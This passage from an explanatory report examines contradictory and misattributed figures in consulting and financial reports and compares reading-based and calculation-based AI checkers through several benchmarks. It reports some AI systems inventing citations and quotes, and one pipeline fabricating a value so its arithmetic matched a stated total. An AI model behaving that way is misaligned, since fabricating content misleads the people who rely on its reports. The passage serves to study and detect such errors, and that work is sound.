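EY withdrew the report and, according to Information Age, said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. GPTZero inferred that AI had written the text, based on its detector and the kinds of mistakes it found. The contradictions alone don't prove this, since people also mix up market sizes. Most of the investigation concerned citations. The report cited Forbes for one use of the $200 billion figure and McKinsey for the other, and GPTZero concluded that both references were fabricated.

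Similar investigations of two other large firms found mainly faulty sources. GPTZero judged only five of the 45 citations in a KPMG report on customer experience to be accurate, and about half of the claims the citations supported appeared to be fake or misattributed. It also noticed that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority in the report, while 71% called it a top priority in another KPMG publication from the same month. These figures are in separate documents and may not conflict, because they may come from different surveys or questions.

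GPTZero found fabricated references and claims that the cited sources didn't support in four reports from PwC Middle East. One report listed 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles in China, but its source listed 3.58 million. GPTZero suggests that the 13 million was a misattributed count of electric cars sold. The Decoder reports that PwC Middle East said it was updating a limited number of citations.

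GPTZero reported no arithmetic contradictions in the KPMG or PwC documents, but it was looking for false citations, so there could be some that it missed.

Deloitte Australia paid a partial refund to a government department in October 2025 after delivering a report with citations that an AI model had invented, according to AB magazine. The revised version removed made-up quotes from a judge and references to reports that didn't exist (Fortune, 2025). Contradictory figures weren't the reason for the refund. EY's report did contain contradictory figures, but GPTZero says its public impact is hard to measure and doesn't attribute any financial loss to them. The losses in the valuation examples above are therefore calculations rather than records of actual losses.

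### What auditors and regulators require

Auditors must look for inconsistent figures, but only in a narrow set of documents. Under the international auditing standard ISA 720, the auditor of a company's accounts must also read the rest of its annual report, compare selected figures, and consider whether anything there is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what the audit revealed. A difference is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. If the chairman's letter gives an operating margin of 15% and the accounts imply 12%, the auditor has to find out which is wrong and ask the company to correct it.

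The auditor must also stay alert to signs of error in material unrelated to the accounts, and the standard's guidance includes internal inconsistencies among those signs. Two conflicting market sizes in an annual report could therefore count. But this duty doesn't guarantee that the rest of the annual report is correct, and it doesn't cover a bank's research on the company or a report that an investor orders from an AI agent.

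In the United States, the main rule for brokers' published research is Rule 2241 from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. It requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that facts in their research come from reliable information. It also requires price targets to have a reasonable basis and a clear explanation of the valuation method. European Union rules on investment recommendations require authors to label forecasts as such and state the material assumptions behind them.

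None of these rules requires an analyst to recalculate a growth rate, but a firm would struggle to show a reasonable basis for a price target that assumes 12% growth when the accompanying forecast shows 9.2%. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. But the duty falls on the firm that publishes the research, so nobody else is responsible for checking a report that an investor generates for private use.

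### Is a visible contradiction the lesser danger?

Readers can spot a problem when figures in a report contradict each other, but they get no such warning when the report repeats the same error throughout. By this argument, a report with a visible contradiction is safer than one that is uniformly wrong.

A careful human reader is less likely to be misled by a report that contradicts itself than by one that is wrong throughout, because the contradiction serves as a warning. Suppose the invented report's table is correct, 30% of readers notice the conflict and resolve it, and the rest are equally likely to use either figure. Then 35% of readers use the wrong growth rate, whereas a report that is wrong throughout misleads everyone who trusts it. The size of this advantage depends on where the wrong figure appears. If it's in the summary, and 90% of the readers who miss the conflict use the summary,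 the share misled rises to 63%. If a program extracts a single growth rate from the report, the warning has no effect.

The EY case supports both sides. GPTZero cited contradictions, among other faults, to argue that the report was unreliable, and anyone with the document could have found them. But the contradictions had no effect for months. The report stayed online from late 2025 until EY withdrew it in May 2026, and in that time an Australian newspaper article that mentioned it appeared in more than 60 papers.

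A contradiction's value as a warning also depends on what people do after they find it. If an editor asks an agent to make the figures agree, the agent could lower the stated growth rate to 9.2% or raise the table's 2030 revenue to $352 million. If the table was right, the second edit spreads the error through the whole report, and readers can no longer catch it by comparing the figures.

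## Finding contradictions by reading and by calculation

A language model can look for conflicting figures by reading the whole report, or a program can extract the report's numbers, recalculate the derived ones and compare the results with the printed values. Reading can catch almost any kind of conflict, but models miss more of them in long documents. Calculation works as well on the fortieth row of a table as on the first, but only if the program has extracted the right numbers and correctly recorded what each one refers to.

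### A model reads the whole report

Lovering and colleagues built a benchmark called FIND to measure how many errors a model finds by reading. It has 375 test documents, 75 from each of five sources, and another 125 for development. Financial experts inserted one error into each document. Of the test errors, 204 are numeric (such as a wrong total), 108 are structural (such as a reference to the wrong table), and 63 are conceptual or logical. Each error took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review.

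Models process text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The median document in FIND has 35,000 tokens, and a quarter have more than 78,000.

The model receives a document and returns a list of inconsistencies, with the conflicting passages and a description of each problem. GPT-4.1 then judges whether any item on the list is the inserted error. In a check of 200 responses, its judgments agreed almost perfectly with human judgments. The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of the inserted errors. The table shows recall on each source for GPT-5 and two other models.

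| Source | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 88% | 83% |
| Credit reports on planned bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 71% | 49% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% | 20% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% | 21% |
| All sources | 63,000 | 64% | 61% | 39% |

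The three models perform almost equally on the short labour reports, so a team that tested them only on short documents could easily choose the wrong one for a long report.

These sources differ in more than length, so Lovering and colleagues also estimated the effect of length while controlling for source and error type. For both GPT-5 and Gemini, recall fell by 2.6 percentage points with each additional 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a model that finds 70% of the errors in a 10,000-token memo would find about 60% in a 50,000-token report. This is a correlation, so other features of long documents may explain part of the drop.

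Numeric errors weren't especially hard for the best model, GPT-5, which found 68% of them, compared with 70% of conceptual errors and 54% of structural ones. However, the experts placed most errors in the first half of a document, and the conflicting passages were on average 30% of the way through. An equity report's valuation usually comes near the end, where FIND provides much less evidence.

### Real errors in long tables

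Inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Lovering and colleagues also tested the models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had already found genuine errors, mostly in long tables. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, finding five of the 45 errors (11%), and GPT-5 found three. The real errors involved 19 passages or table cells on average, compared with about five for the inserted errors in FIND. The difference arose mainly because many of the real errors were wrong totals of long columns. Experts told the researchers that checking the tables in one such document for consistency takes about four hours on average.

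GPT-5 did find other errors in those reports. In a sample of 25, it flagged four possible errors per report, and financial experts judged half of them to be real inconsistencies. But it rarely found the error that the analysts had found, so someone who fixed everything on its list could still publish a report with a wrong total.

The experts also graded GPT-5's suggestions for 25 documents from each of FIND's five sources. GPT-5 made 2.6 suggestions per document, and 52.5% of them were real inconsistencies. That leaves between one and two false alarms per document, few enough for a person to go through. But suggestions can be difficult to judge. The experts initially agreed on only 59% of the items they graded and settled the rest by discussion.

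The results were better for scientific papers. GPT-5 read 50 arXiv papers on computational linguistics, 25 of which contained an error that their authors had later corrected. It found 12 of the 25 known errors and made 196 other suggestions. Two of the researchers judged 136 of those suggestions (69%) legitimate. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

Models can also find implied conflicts while reading. When Lovering and colleagues ran Gemini on a draft of their own paper, it flagged a table that gave a total running time of six hours for 420 documents but an average of 2.1 minutes per document. Six hours divided by 420 is 0.86 minutes. This check is like dividing EBITDA by revenue, and nobody had told the model which numbers to divide.

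### Newer models and better instructions

All the models in FIND's published results date from 2025, so its scores probably understate what newer models can do. Zubeldia and colleagues tested three newer models on 15 astronomy papers from April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from July. They planted 45 numerical errors in each group, along with errors in mathematics, citations and general content. One edit changed a running time from four minutes to six, but the same sentence gave a 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours, which implies 3.9 minutes.

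Each model read the papers under three sets of instructions. The shortest asked for a referee's report. A 471-word version listed four kinds of error to look for, including inconsistent numbers. The longest, at almost 6,000 words, explained in detail how to look for them. The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs. The table shows how many of the numerical errors each system found, with astronomy first and machine learning second.

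| System | Short request | 471 words | About 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80%, 80% | 89%, 96% | 80%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56%, 56% | 87%, 80% | 79%, 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13%, 4% | 29%, 64% | 58%, 58% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 42%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 91%, 87% |

With only 45 errors in each group, gaps of a few points mean little, but the large gaps show that a model needs to be told what to look for. Claude Code could run Python under all the instructions, yet on the astronomy papers it wrote no scripts when given the short request. With the longest instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found more than twice as many numerical errors. A user who only asks an agent to "check this report" may therefore get no calculations.

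With the short request, GPT-5.5 found every blatant numerical error, such as shares that add up to 115%, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astronomy and 47% in machine learning. Subtle errors included a number whose second decimal differed between a paper's summary and its main text. A growth rate of 9.3% beside a table that implies 9.2% would be about as hard to notice.

These results can't replace a new run of FIND. No paper had more than 20 pages, and an equity report can have twice as many, with far more tables.

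Asking the model more than once may also help. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, removed each sentence that a model had flagged, gave it the shortened document and repeated this until it found nothing more. They then asked it to discard weak findings. This identified the inconsistent sentences better than the other prompting methods they tried, but they used older models and documents of about 38 sentences. In a financial report, deleting the sentence that gives 12% growth after its first conflict could hide other conflicts involving the same sentence. A safer variant would keep the text intact and give the model a list of the contradictions already found.

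### A calculating checker, step by step

A checker that calculates has to extract the numbers, match those that should agree, choose a formula, recalculate, compare the result with the stated figure, and show the outcome to a reader. The invented report from earlier, with its stated growth of 12% and margin of 25%, can serve as an example.

The checker first records each number with its binding. These five records are enough to test both assumptions:

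| Printed value | Concept | Period | Unit | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Growth in total revenue | 2025 to 2030 | % a year | Assumptions |
| 25 | EBITDA margin | 2030 | % | Assumptions |
| 200 | Total revenue | 2025 | $ million | Forecast table |
| 310 | Total revenue | 2030 | $ million | Forecast table |
| 65 | EBITDA | 2030 | $ million | Forecast table |

The entity, scope and scenario are the same in every row: the invented company, all its divisions and the main forecast.

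Extraction errors can hide a contradiction. Suppose a page break splits the forecast table and the program loses the column for 2027. If it counts yearly steps from the five remaining columns, it gets four instead of five, and the stated 12% then appears correct. Subtracting the years in the column headings avoids this, because 2030 minus 2025 is still five when a middle column is missing. Other extraction errors cause false alarms. For example, accountants often print losses in brackets, and a program that drops the brackets turns a loss into a profit.

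Next, the checker matches figures that should agree. It has to match "revenue" in the assumptions section with the total revenue row rather than the equipment or services row, which imply growth of 7.0% and 14.9% a year. A sentence elsewhere that gives services growth of 15% a year would be correct, but if the program dropped the word "services", it would compare that 15% with the 9.2% for total revenue and report a false contradiction.

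The right formula depends on the wording. "Grows 12% a year from 2025 to 2030" describes a compound annual growth rate over five years. "EBITDA grows 62.5% by 2030" describes total growth, and it is correct because 65/40 − 1 = 62.5%. A program that applied the annual formula to the second sentence would get 10.2% and raise another false alarm.

Ordinary code can then do the arithmetic and allow for rounding. In the invented report, both gaps are too large to come from rounding, so the checker records two contradictions. The arithmetic is the most reliable step because it needs no judgement once the inputs and formula are fixed.

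One wrong cell can cause several checks to fail. If the table gave total revenue for 2030 as 301 instead of 310, the segments would no longer add up to the total, and any printed growth rate or margin calculated from 310 would also fail its check. The checker should group failed checks that share a number. This shortens the list, and the shared number is a good place to start looking for the mistake.

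Finally, the reader needs to see both passages and the calculation. For the growth rate, the checker would quote the 12% with its page number, show the two revenue cells, and print the formula with its five steps and result. The reader could then spot a bad match in seconds. If the alarm read only "inconsistent growth rate", they would have to search the report for the figures.

Gemini's review of the draft by Lovering and colleagues shows why a person should make the final decision. The model correctly multiplied the number of arXiv papers by the average number of suggestions per paper and got about 208, but the draft's summary gave 196. The researchers had left out 12 errors they already knew about, and the summary didn't mention this. It needed a few words explaining the exclusion, and changing either number would have introduced an error.

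Labels for the type of conflict could help with such decisions, but programs don't assign them reliably yet. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short synthetic passages that each contained one of 11 types of conflict, including numerical, unit, period and scope conflicts. A small model trained for the task chose the correct type 62% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. A classifier did better when it was given the two conflicting claims, but it improved less when a program had located those claims.

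### Matching numbers across tables

Matching is the weakest step because there are so many possible pairs. Even the small invented report has 26 numbers (24 cells and two assumptions), which form 325 pairs. The auditor's reports studied in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) average 8,825 numbers in their tables, which form about 39 million pairs. In nearly all of these pairs, the two numbers are unrelated.

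Pang and colleagues looked for pairs of table cells that state the same fact, such as a company's net assets at the end of 2024. More than a fifth of the numerical facts in such documents appear more than once. Their system, CoFiTCheck, has a coarse stage and a fine stage.

In the coarse stage, a small language model reads each table and turns every number into an embedding, a list of values that represents what the number means in its context. Numbers with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system can quickly discard most pairs. In the fine stage, a larger model takes each remaining pair, along with both tables, and decides whether the two numbers refer to the same fact.

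All the numbers in the tables are hidden from the larger model. Otherwise it could learn to match cells because their values are equal, and it would then miss the pairs of cells that should be equal but aren't, which matter most to a checker. Once the system has matched the cells, a simple rule can compare their values.

The data consisted of 1,232 Chinese disclosure documents with matches labelled by hand. The researchers kept a tenth of the documents for testing. The table gives the results for the largest version, whose second stage has seven billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Precision and recall here refer to matches, not contradictions.

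| Document type | Numbers per document | True matches per document | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's reports | 8,825 | 1,130 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Share offering prospectuses | 4,546 | 973 | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Annual reports | 6,142 | 717 | 91.0% | 91.9% |

An earlier system, AutoCheck, had 74.8% precision and 76.0% recall on the same auditor's reports. General-purpose models were also less accurate than CoFiTCheck's trained model. On 1,000 pairs that had passed the coarse stage, OpenAI's o1 had 76.8% precision and 78.0% recall, compared with 90.0% and 92.9% for the trained model. Newer general-purpose models might do better than o1, which dates from 2024.

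The coarse stage makes the method practical. CoFiTCheck takes about 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards, but Pang and colleagues estimate that it would take almost 13 days if the larger model had to examine every pair. However, the coarse stage also discards some true matches, which the fine stage can't recover. Making the filter stricter speeds up the method but discards more true matches.

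These scores measure matching, and the system could be much worse at finding contradictions. In an average annual report, it would find about 659 of the 717 true matches and add about 65 false ones. Most true matches have equal values and raise no alarm, but most false ones would raise one because they link unrelated numbers, which usually differ. If five of the 717 true matches were real contradictions, the system would probably catch four or five of them, but the reader might have to check as many as 70 alarms. So although 91% of the system's matches are correct, only about 7% of its alarms might be real contradictions. These figures are estimates from average scores, because Pang and colleagues didn't count how many wrong numbers their system found.

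A missed match matters less when a figure appears often. Three copies of one number form three pairs, so if the system misses the match between the first and third copies, it can still connect them through the second.

CoFiTCheck would miss both contradictions in the invented report. It compares table cells that state the same fact, but the 12% is in a sentence and relates to the revenue row only through a formula. Matching derived figures is harder because a program has to find every input. The program could find the right revenue row and still take the starting value from the wrong year.

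### A numerics module that combines both methods

Zubeldia and colleagues built their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, whose numerics module combines calculation with reading. The module is designed mainly to deal with extraction errors. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each statement, they copy the number exactly as printed, quote at least eight consecutive words around it, and assign it to one of eleven kinds of check. These include the totals and ratios mentioned earlier, agreement between the summary and the main text, and constants that should stay the same throughout.

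The program keeps a statement only if both models gave the same passage, number and kind of check. A third model, GPT-4.1, then extracts the number from the passage without seeing the others' answer. If its answer differs, the program doesn't run the check. The program is therefore unlikely to use an invented or misread number, because all three models would have to make the same mistake.

Code then performs the calculation. After that, GPT-5.5 receives the results and reads the whole paper again, looking for errors the extractors missed and for quantities that have different values in distant parts of the text. It must support each finding with an exact quotation, and the final report marks these findings as not verified by calculation.

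Requiring two models to agree makes the checks more trustworthy but reduces their number. If each model independently listed 90% of the statements worth checking, both would list only 81% of them. The results suggest that selection is the main problem. Skepthical found 36 of the 45 numerical errors planted in the astronomy papers. Its numerics module found 27 of the 45 (60%), and its other modules found the other nine. The errors that the numerics module missed were in statements it had never selected for checking. The split between modules is approximate because a language model worked out which module had found each error in a single pass.

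In the invented report, the module could catch the wrong margin, since dividing 65 by 310 is an ordinary ratio check. It has no check for compound growth, so only GPT-5.5's final reading could catch the 12%. A version for financial reports would need the identities described earlier, such as the one linking growth in revenue, margin and profit.

### How reading and calculation compare

The tests by Zubeldia and colleagues allow the most direct comparison, because every system read the same papers. Skepthical, which uses fixed checks, found 80% of the numerical errors in astronomy and 91% in machine learning. The best reader, GPT-5.5 with the longest instructions, did equally well in a single reading. Claude Code, which chose its own calculations, did better than Skepthical in astronomy, finding 91%. It found 87% in machine learning, but its difference from Skepthical there could be due to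 chance.

Recall could differ in a longer report. FIND shows that reading gets less reliable as documents grow and misses most known errors in long tables. A program can add up a hundred rows as easily as five if it has extracted the table correctly, but long tables are harder to extract. Nobody has run a calculating checker on the 45 financial reports from FIND, so its advantage over reading there is an inference.

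Skepthical and Claude Code missed different errors. On the numerical errors in astronomy, their results agreed barely more often than by chance. If their misses were independent, both would miss a given error 1.8% of the time (20% × 9%). Running both would therefore find nearly all the errors, though 45 errors are too few to measure the combined rate precisely.

On papers with no planted errors, 2.8% of Skepthical's alarms in astronomy and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. With the same instructions, the single models ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. These rates cover every kind of alarm, and about half of the false ones came from mathematics. They look much better than GPT-5's rate on FIND, where almost half the suggestions were not real inconsistencies. However, Zubeldia and colleagues put doubtful alarms in a separate category and used mostly models as judges, while FIND used financial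 experts. With the 471-word instructions, which did well on recall, the single models had false-alarm rates of 17% to 27% in astronomy.

Running costs are unlikely to decide the choice between these methods, since all are small next to four hours of an expert's time. A single reading with the longest instructions cost an average of $0.55 and took about two minutes per paper. Claude Code cost the equivalent of $1.73 and took nine minutes. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, including its checks of citations and mathematics. A person still has to review the alarms, so a cheap checker with many false alarms can cost more overall than an expensive one with few. Even so, Pang and colleagues report that AutoCheck, despite its lower accuracy, reduced auditing hours by 52% to 68%.

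Reading and calculation miss different kinds of error. A reader can overlook a small discrepancy, a wrong total in a long column or one of several conflicts in a long report. A calculating checker misses any number it didn't extract and any conflict for which it has no formula. For example, the Home Depot memo gives a fall of 0.3% and, in the next sentence, claims that no listed driver had declined. A calculating checker would probably miss this because the second sentence contains no figure to recalculate, while a model that reads both sentences has a good chance of catching it. But a calculation leaves a record, so anyone can repeat it. When a model reads a report and finds nothing, the user can't tell which figures it compared.

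For a long financial report, it therefore makes sense to check the tables and main assumptions by calculation first. A model can then look for conflicts in the prose, with the report and the calculated results in its input.

### Checking a report with a spreadsheet

A person can do the most important checks without special software. If time is short, it is best to start with the numbers the valuation depends on, usually final-year revenue, the margin and the long-run growth rate. The formulas below assume that the invented report's table is in a spreadsheet with the years in B1 to G1, equipment revenue in row 2, services revenue in row 3, total revenue in row 4 and EBITDA in row 5.

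1. Copy the forecast table into the spreadsheet, including the years and the unit. In a spare row, enter `=B2+B3-B4` and extend it across all six years. Any result other than zero is a copying mistake, a rounding difference or a contradiction.
2. On a second sheet, list every growth rate, margin and forecast in the summary, assumptions and valuation sections. Give each one its page number and exact wording, then add its entity, concept, period, unit, scope and scenario. Leave a cell blank if the report doesn't provide the information.
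3. Beside each figure, note which table cells it should agree with. If two rows fit equally well, write down both, because the report may be missing a label.
4. Recalculate the figure. For revenue growth, `=(G4/B4)^(1/(G1-B1))-1` gives 9.2%. It takes the number of steps from the years themselves, so nobody has to count columns. For the 2030 margin, `=G5/G4` gives 21.0%.
5. Allow for rounding. For a table in whole millions, `=((G4-0.5)/(B4+0.5))^(1/(G1-B1))-1` gives the lowest possible growth rate, and swapping the plus and minus signs inside the inner brackets gives the highest. If that range doesn't overlap the range of the printed rate, rounding can't explain the difference.
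6. Search the report for other mentions of the same figures, using words such as "growth" and "margin" as well as the numbers themselves. Compare every mention with the recalculated value, including those in charts and footnotes, which a text search may miss.
7. For each mismatch, look for an explanation in the notes, headings and scenario descriptions. Record it as a contradiction, a missing label or inconclusive, with both page numbers and the calculation. Don't change either figure until someone has traced both to their sources.

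## Why a consistent report can still be wrong

A reader who recalculates every figure in a report and finds no contradictions may decide that the report is reliable. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Every growth rate, margin and total matches the figures it comes from.
2. Figures that match each other are correct.
3. So the report's figures are correct.

A correct calculation gives a wrong result if its input is wrong, so the figures in a report can all be consistent with each other and still be based on a mistake.

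Suppose an editor corrects the invented report's text to match its table, with growth of 9.2% a year and a 2030 margin of 21%. Both are sensible assumptions for the company. But the agent took the 2025 revenue of $200 million from a competitor's row in an industry table, and the company's own revenue was $160 million. At the same growth rate, the company would reach $248 million in 2030 instead of $310 million, and its EBITDA would be $52 million instead of $65 million. At ten times EBITDA, the report values the company at $650 million, which is 25% more than the $520 million that the correct inputs would give. Recalculating the report's figures would not reveal the error, because they are all consistent with the wrong starting revenue.

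Growth rates and margins are ratios, so they don't change when every figure is wrong by the same factor. If every revenue figure is k times too large, the CAGR is (kVₙ / kV₀)^(1/n) − 1, and the k cancels. A table in the wrong currency, or in thousands but labeled as millions, can therefore have consistent growth rates. So can a table that lists each year's revenue under the following year.

A contradiction proves that at least one figure is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that any figure is right.

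### When agreement is weak evidence

Two matching figures support each other only if the agent obtained them separately. In most reports they share an input, so they would match even if that input were wrong.

*FinVeriQA* shows this with an experiment that altered values in the evidence given to a Mistral model and compared several of its answers to the same questions. The answers agreed with each other as often as before (a score of 0.59), but accuracy fell to zero because each answer relied on the same wrong number. With all the evidence altered and no verification, every answer was wrong and carried no warning. A check that used the same evidence as the answer reduced the share of these silent errors to 65%, and one that used evidence from an independent source reduced it to 23%. These errors were planted, and when the model received passages that were merely easy to confuse, it mostly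 declined to answer.

A model can also make figures agree by inventing a number. *LAVA* (2026), which presents a framework for auditing financial documents, gives an example of a pipeline that made up a value so that the arithmetic matched a stated total. A program that added up the items would find nothing wrong. The same could happen in a forecast table if an agent filled the gap between the segments and the total with a row called "other".

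Forecasts sometimes start from wrong values. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand office documents, includes a request for a five-year discounted cash flow analysis with specified growth rates. It reports that one model gave the company's 2025 revenue as $2,949 million, but the filing has $2,977 million. The difference is slightly under 1%, and applying the specified growth rates would carry it through all five years of the revenue forecast. Recalculating those rates from the forecast couldn't reveal the mistake.

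### Right number, wrong account

The NumTrace benchmark, whose five-part definition of binding appeared earlier, measures how often agents attach a real number to the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues wrote 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing database. The questions cover financial statements (120), executives' deferred pay (200), and Form 13F (220), on which large investment managers list the shares they hold.

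Three agents answered the questions, running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose formulas and wrote a short report with citations. Ordinary software ran the searches and the arithmetic. A scoring program then gave each number in the report three separate verdicts:

- **Value:** do the digits match the cited source, or does the arithmetic follow from the cited inputs?
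- **Binding:** does the number refer to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the report claims?
- **Support:** is the source authoritative, and does it back both the number and its binding?

One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, so it passed the value check, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645 shares, about 11,000 times as many, so the answer failed on binding and support. If a report multiplied 256 by the share price, the resulting value would be consistent with the share count but wrong by the same factor.

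The table shows how common these "right number, wrong account" errors were among the numbers that the program could score.

| Agent | Numbers scored | Passed value | Passed binding | Right number, wrong account | The same, financial statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 5.4% |

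Among numbers that failed at least one check, between 67.5% (DeepSeek) and 81.8% (Claude) were correct figures applied to the wrong thing. Agents rarely miscopied digits, so a check that only compares digits with the source would have passed most of these numbers.

The last column is the most relevant to company reports, and its rates are much lower. Many of the other errors came from questions about groups of affiliated investment managers, like the one about Point72. Those questions made up 11% of the total but 44% of the errors, and covered only nine usable groups. But even low rates add up in a long report. If a report had sixty independent figures from financial statements, the chance of at least one such error would be about 35% at GPT-6 Astra's rate, 66% at Claude's and 96% at DeepSeek's.

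The definition is also broader than the name suggests, because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. When asked how the value of Jefferies Financial Group's largest holdings had changed, DeepSeek's agent correctly subtracted one value of Alphabet shares from another and got $243.5 million. The largest holding was an index fund, whose value had risen by $70.7 million. Leaving out cases where only the calculated result was wrong lowers the shares of failing numbers to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half for each agent.

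The scoring program made mistakes too. Before debugging it, Zhu and colleagues sampled 224 failures and found that 172 were errors in the program, not in Claude's answers. Fixing these errors raised Claude's pass rate for binding from 70.8% to 93.8%. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 numbers from all three agents and estimated that about 20% of the remaining binding failures were still false alarms, while about 5% of the passes should have failed. The analyst's labels confirmed the main pattern, since 86% of the failing numbers in that sample were correct but had the wrong account.

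Some errors also came from limited searching. In a separate test, six searches found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. An agent that could keep searching might do better.

### What two arithmetic errors in 190 mean for recalculation

NumTrace is consistent with the FinVerify error counts described earlier. Guan and colleagues used a model to label 190 wrong answers and didn't check the labels by hand. The model labeled 145 as source errors and only two as arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity errors.

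These counts come from short answers, and recalculation may find more than about 1% of errors in a long report. The agent might use the wrong revenue in one section and the right revenue in another, and recalculating a margin could reveal the difference. The counts don't measure how often this happens.

The labels can also miss arithmetic errors, because each label covers only the earliest mistake. An answer that started from the wrong revenue and later added two numbers incorrectly would count only as a source error. In contrast, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* found that arithmetic and ratio errors were common, including wrong numerators, wrong denominators and faulty conversions to yearly rates. The findings differ partly because Guan and colleagues count a wrong denominator, as in the Caterpillar example, as a wrong formula or definition rather than an arithmetic error.

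The count does show that correct arithmetic is a weak reason to trust an agent's answer. One agent reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. The agent had used a table of total income before tax instead of one of income from continuing operations. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), another test on financial documents, describes similar failures, in which a model finds the right table but reads the wrong row, or finds the right company but not the right period.

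### Accept, reject or abstain

Guan and colleagues built FinVerify to catch such errors before anyone uses the answer. A language model first extracts the numbers, periods, units and formula behind the answer, with an exact quotation for each number. Code discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence. Fixed rules then determine which of five groups of checks apply: dates, sources, comparability, accounting, and financial definitions.

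FinVerify accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, and rejects it if any check proves a violation. If it finds no violation but lacks the evidence to complete a check, it abstains, because a missing document doesn't prove that a number is wrong.

An answer about Texas Instruments shows why an outside source helps. A model gave the company's current assets for fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million, the sum of 3,225, 1,656, 1,963 and 2,102. The addition is correct and each number is real, but the company's filing lists five items in that total, and the model left out inventory of $4,804 million. The correct total is $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer, whereas a program that only repeated the model's addition would have accepted it.

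Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language-model judge on five sets of answers. Each pair of numbers in the table lists FinVerify first and the judge second.

| Answers checked | Number (wrong) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step agent answers | 357 (190) | 21, 120 | 65, 12 | 67, 1 | 76.7%, 56.4% |
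| Subtotals from company filings | 600 (99) | 1, 4 | 17, 247 | 4, 3 | 99.8%, 98.4% |
| Varied questions about filings | 67 (22) | 4, 10 | 6, 22 | 17, 0 | 87.9%, 69.7% |
| FinQA (passages and tables) | 600 (117) | 49, 26 | 46, 333 | 83, 24 | 89.0%, 85.2% |
| TAT-QA (passages and tables) | 600 (59) | 43, 15 | 13, 338 | 39, 5 | 92.1%, 93.1% |

FinVerify did best on subtotals, where it could look up the facts and addition rules that companies had filed in XBRL. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numbers there. In FinQA and TAT-QA it had only the passage and table that came with each question, and it rejected just 25 wrong answers in the first set and four in the second. The judge accepted fewer wrong answers in those two sets, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones.

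On the multi-step answers, which most resemble an analyst's work, FinVerify greatly reduced the number of wrong answers accepted. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct ones, so a person would have to review many good answers. The result may also make FinVerify look better than it is, because Guan and colleagues designed its five groups of checks using the wrong answers in the same set.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the method. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it didn't have access to the filings or filing tables that FinVerify used in the first three sets. A stronger judge with the same documents might have done much better.

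*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) took a similar approach and introduced the set of subtotal questions. Its system finds the inputs among a company's XBRL facts and sets the formula without using the model's answer. It then accepts the answer, rejects it or abstains. Across the 18 combinations of six answering models and three sets of questions, none of the answers it accepted was known to be wrong. In two of these combinations it accepted only ten answers, too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

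VeriFin and FinVerify checked the same 600 subtotal answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 501 were correct. VeriFin accepted 455 correct answers and no wrong ones, while FinVerify accepted 484 correct answers and one wrong one. The correct answers that VeriFin rejected included one for fiscal 2025 that it had compared with facts for fiscal 2026, so a checker can make the same binding errors as the agent it checks.

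### Why finding the number isn't enough

The simplest external check is to search the sources for the number. The best measurement of how badly this check can fail comes from scientific papers written by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions. They had all the result files the agents had produced, so they could look for the experiment behind each number.

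Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors instead of results. Another 158 came from the right result, 47 came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and six weren't in the agent's files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but misattributed. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

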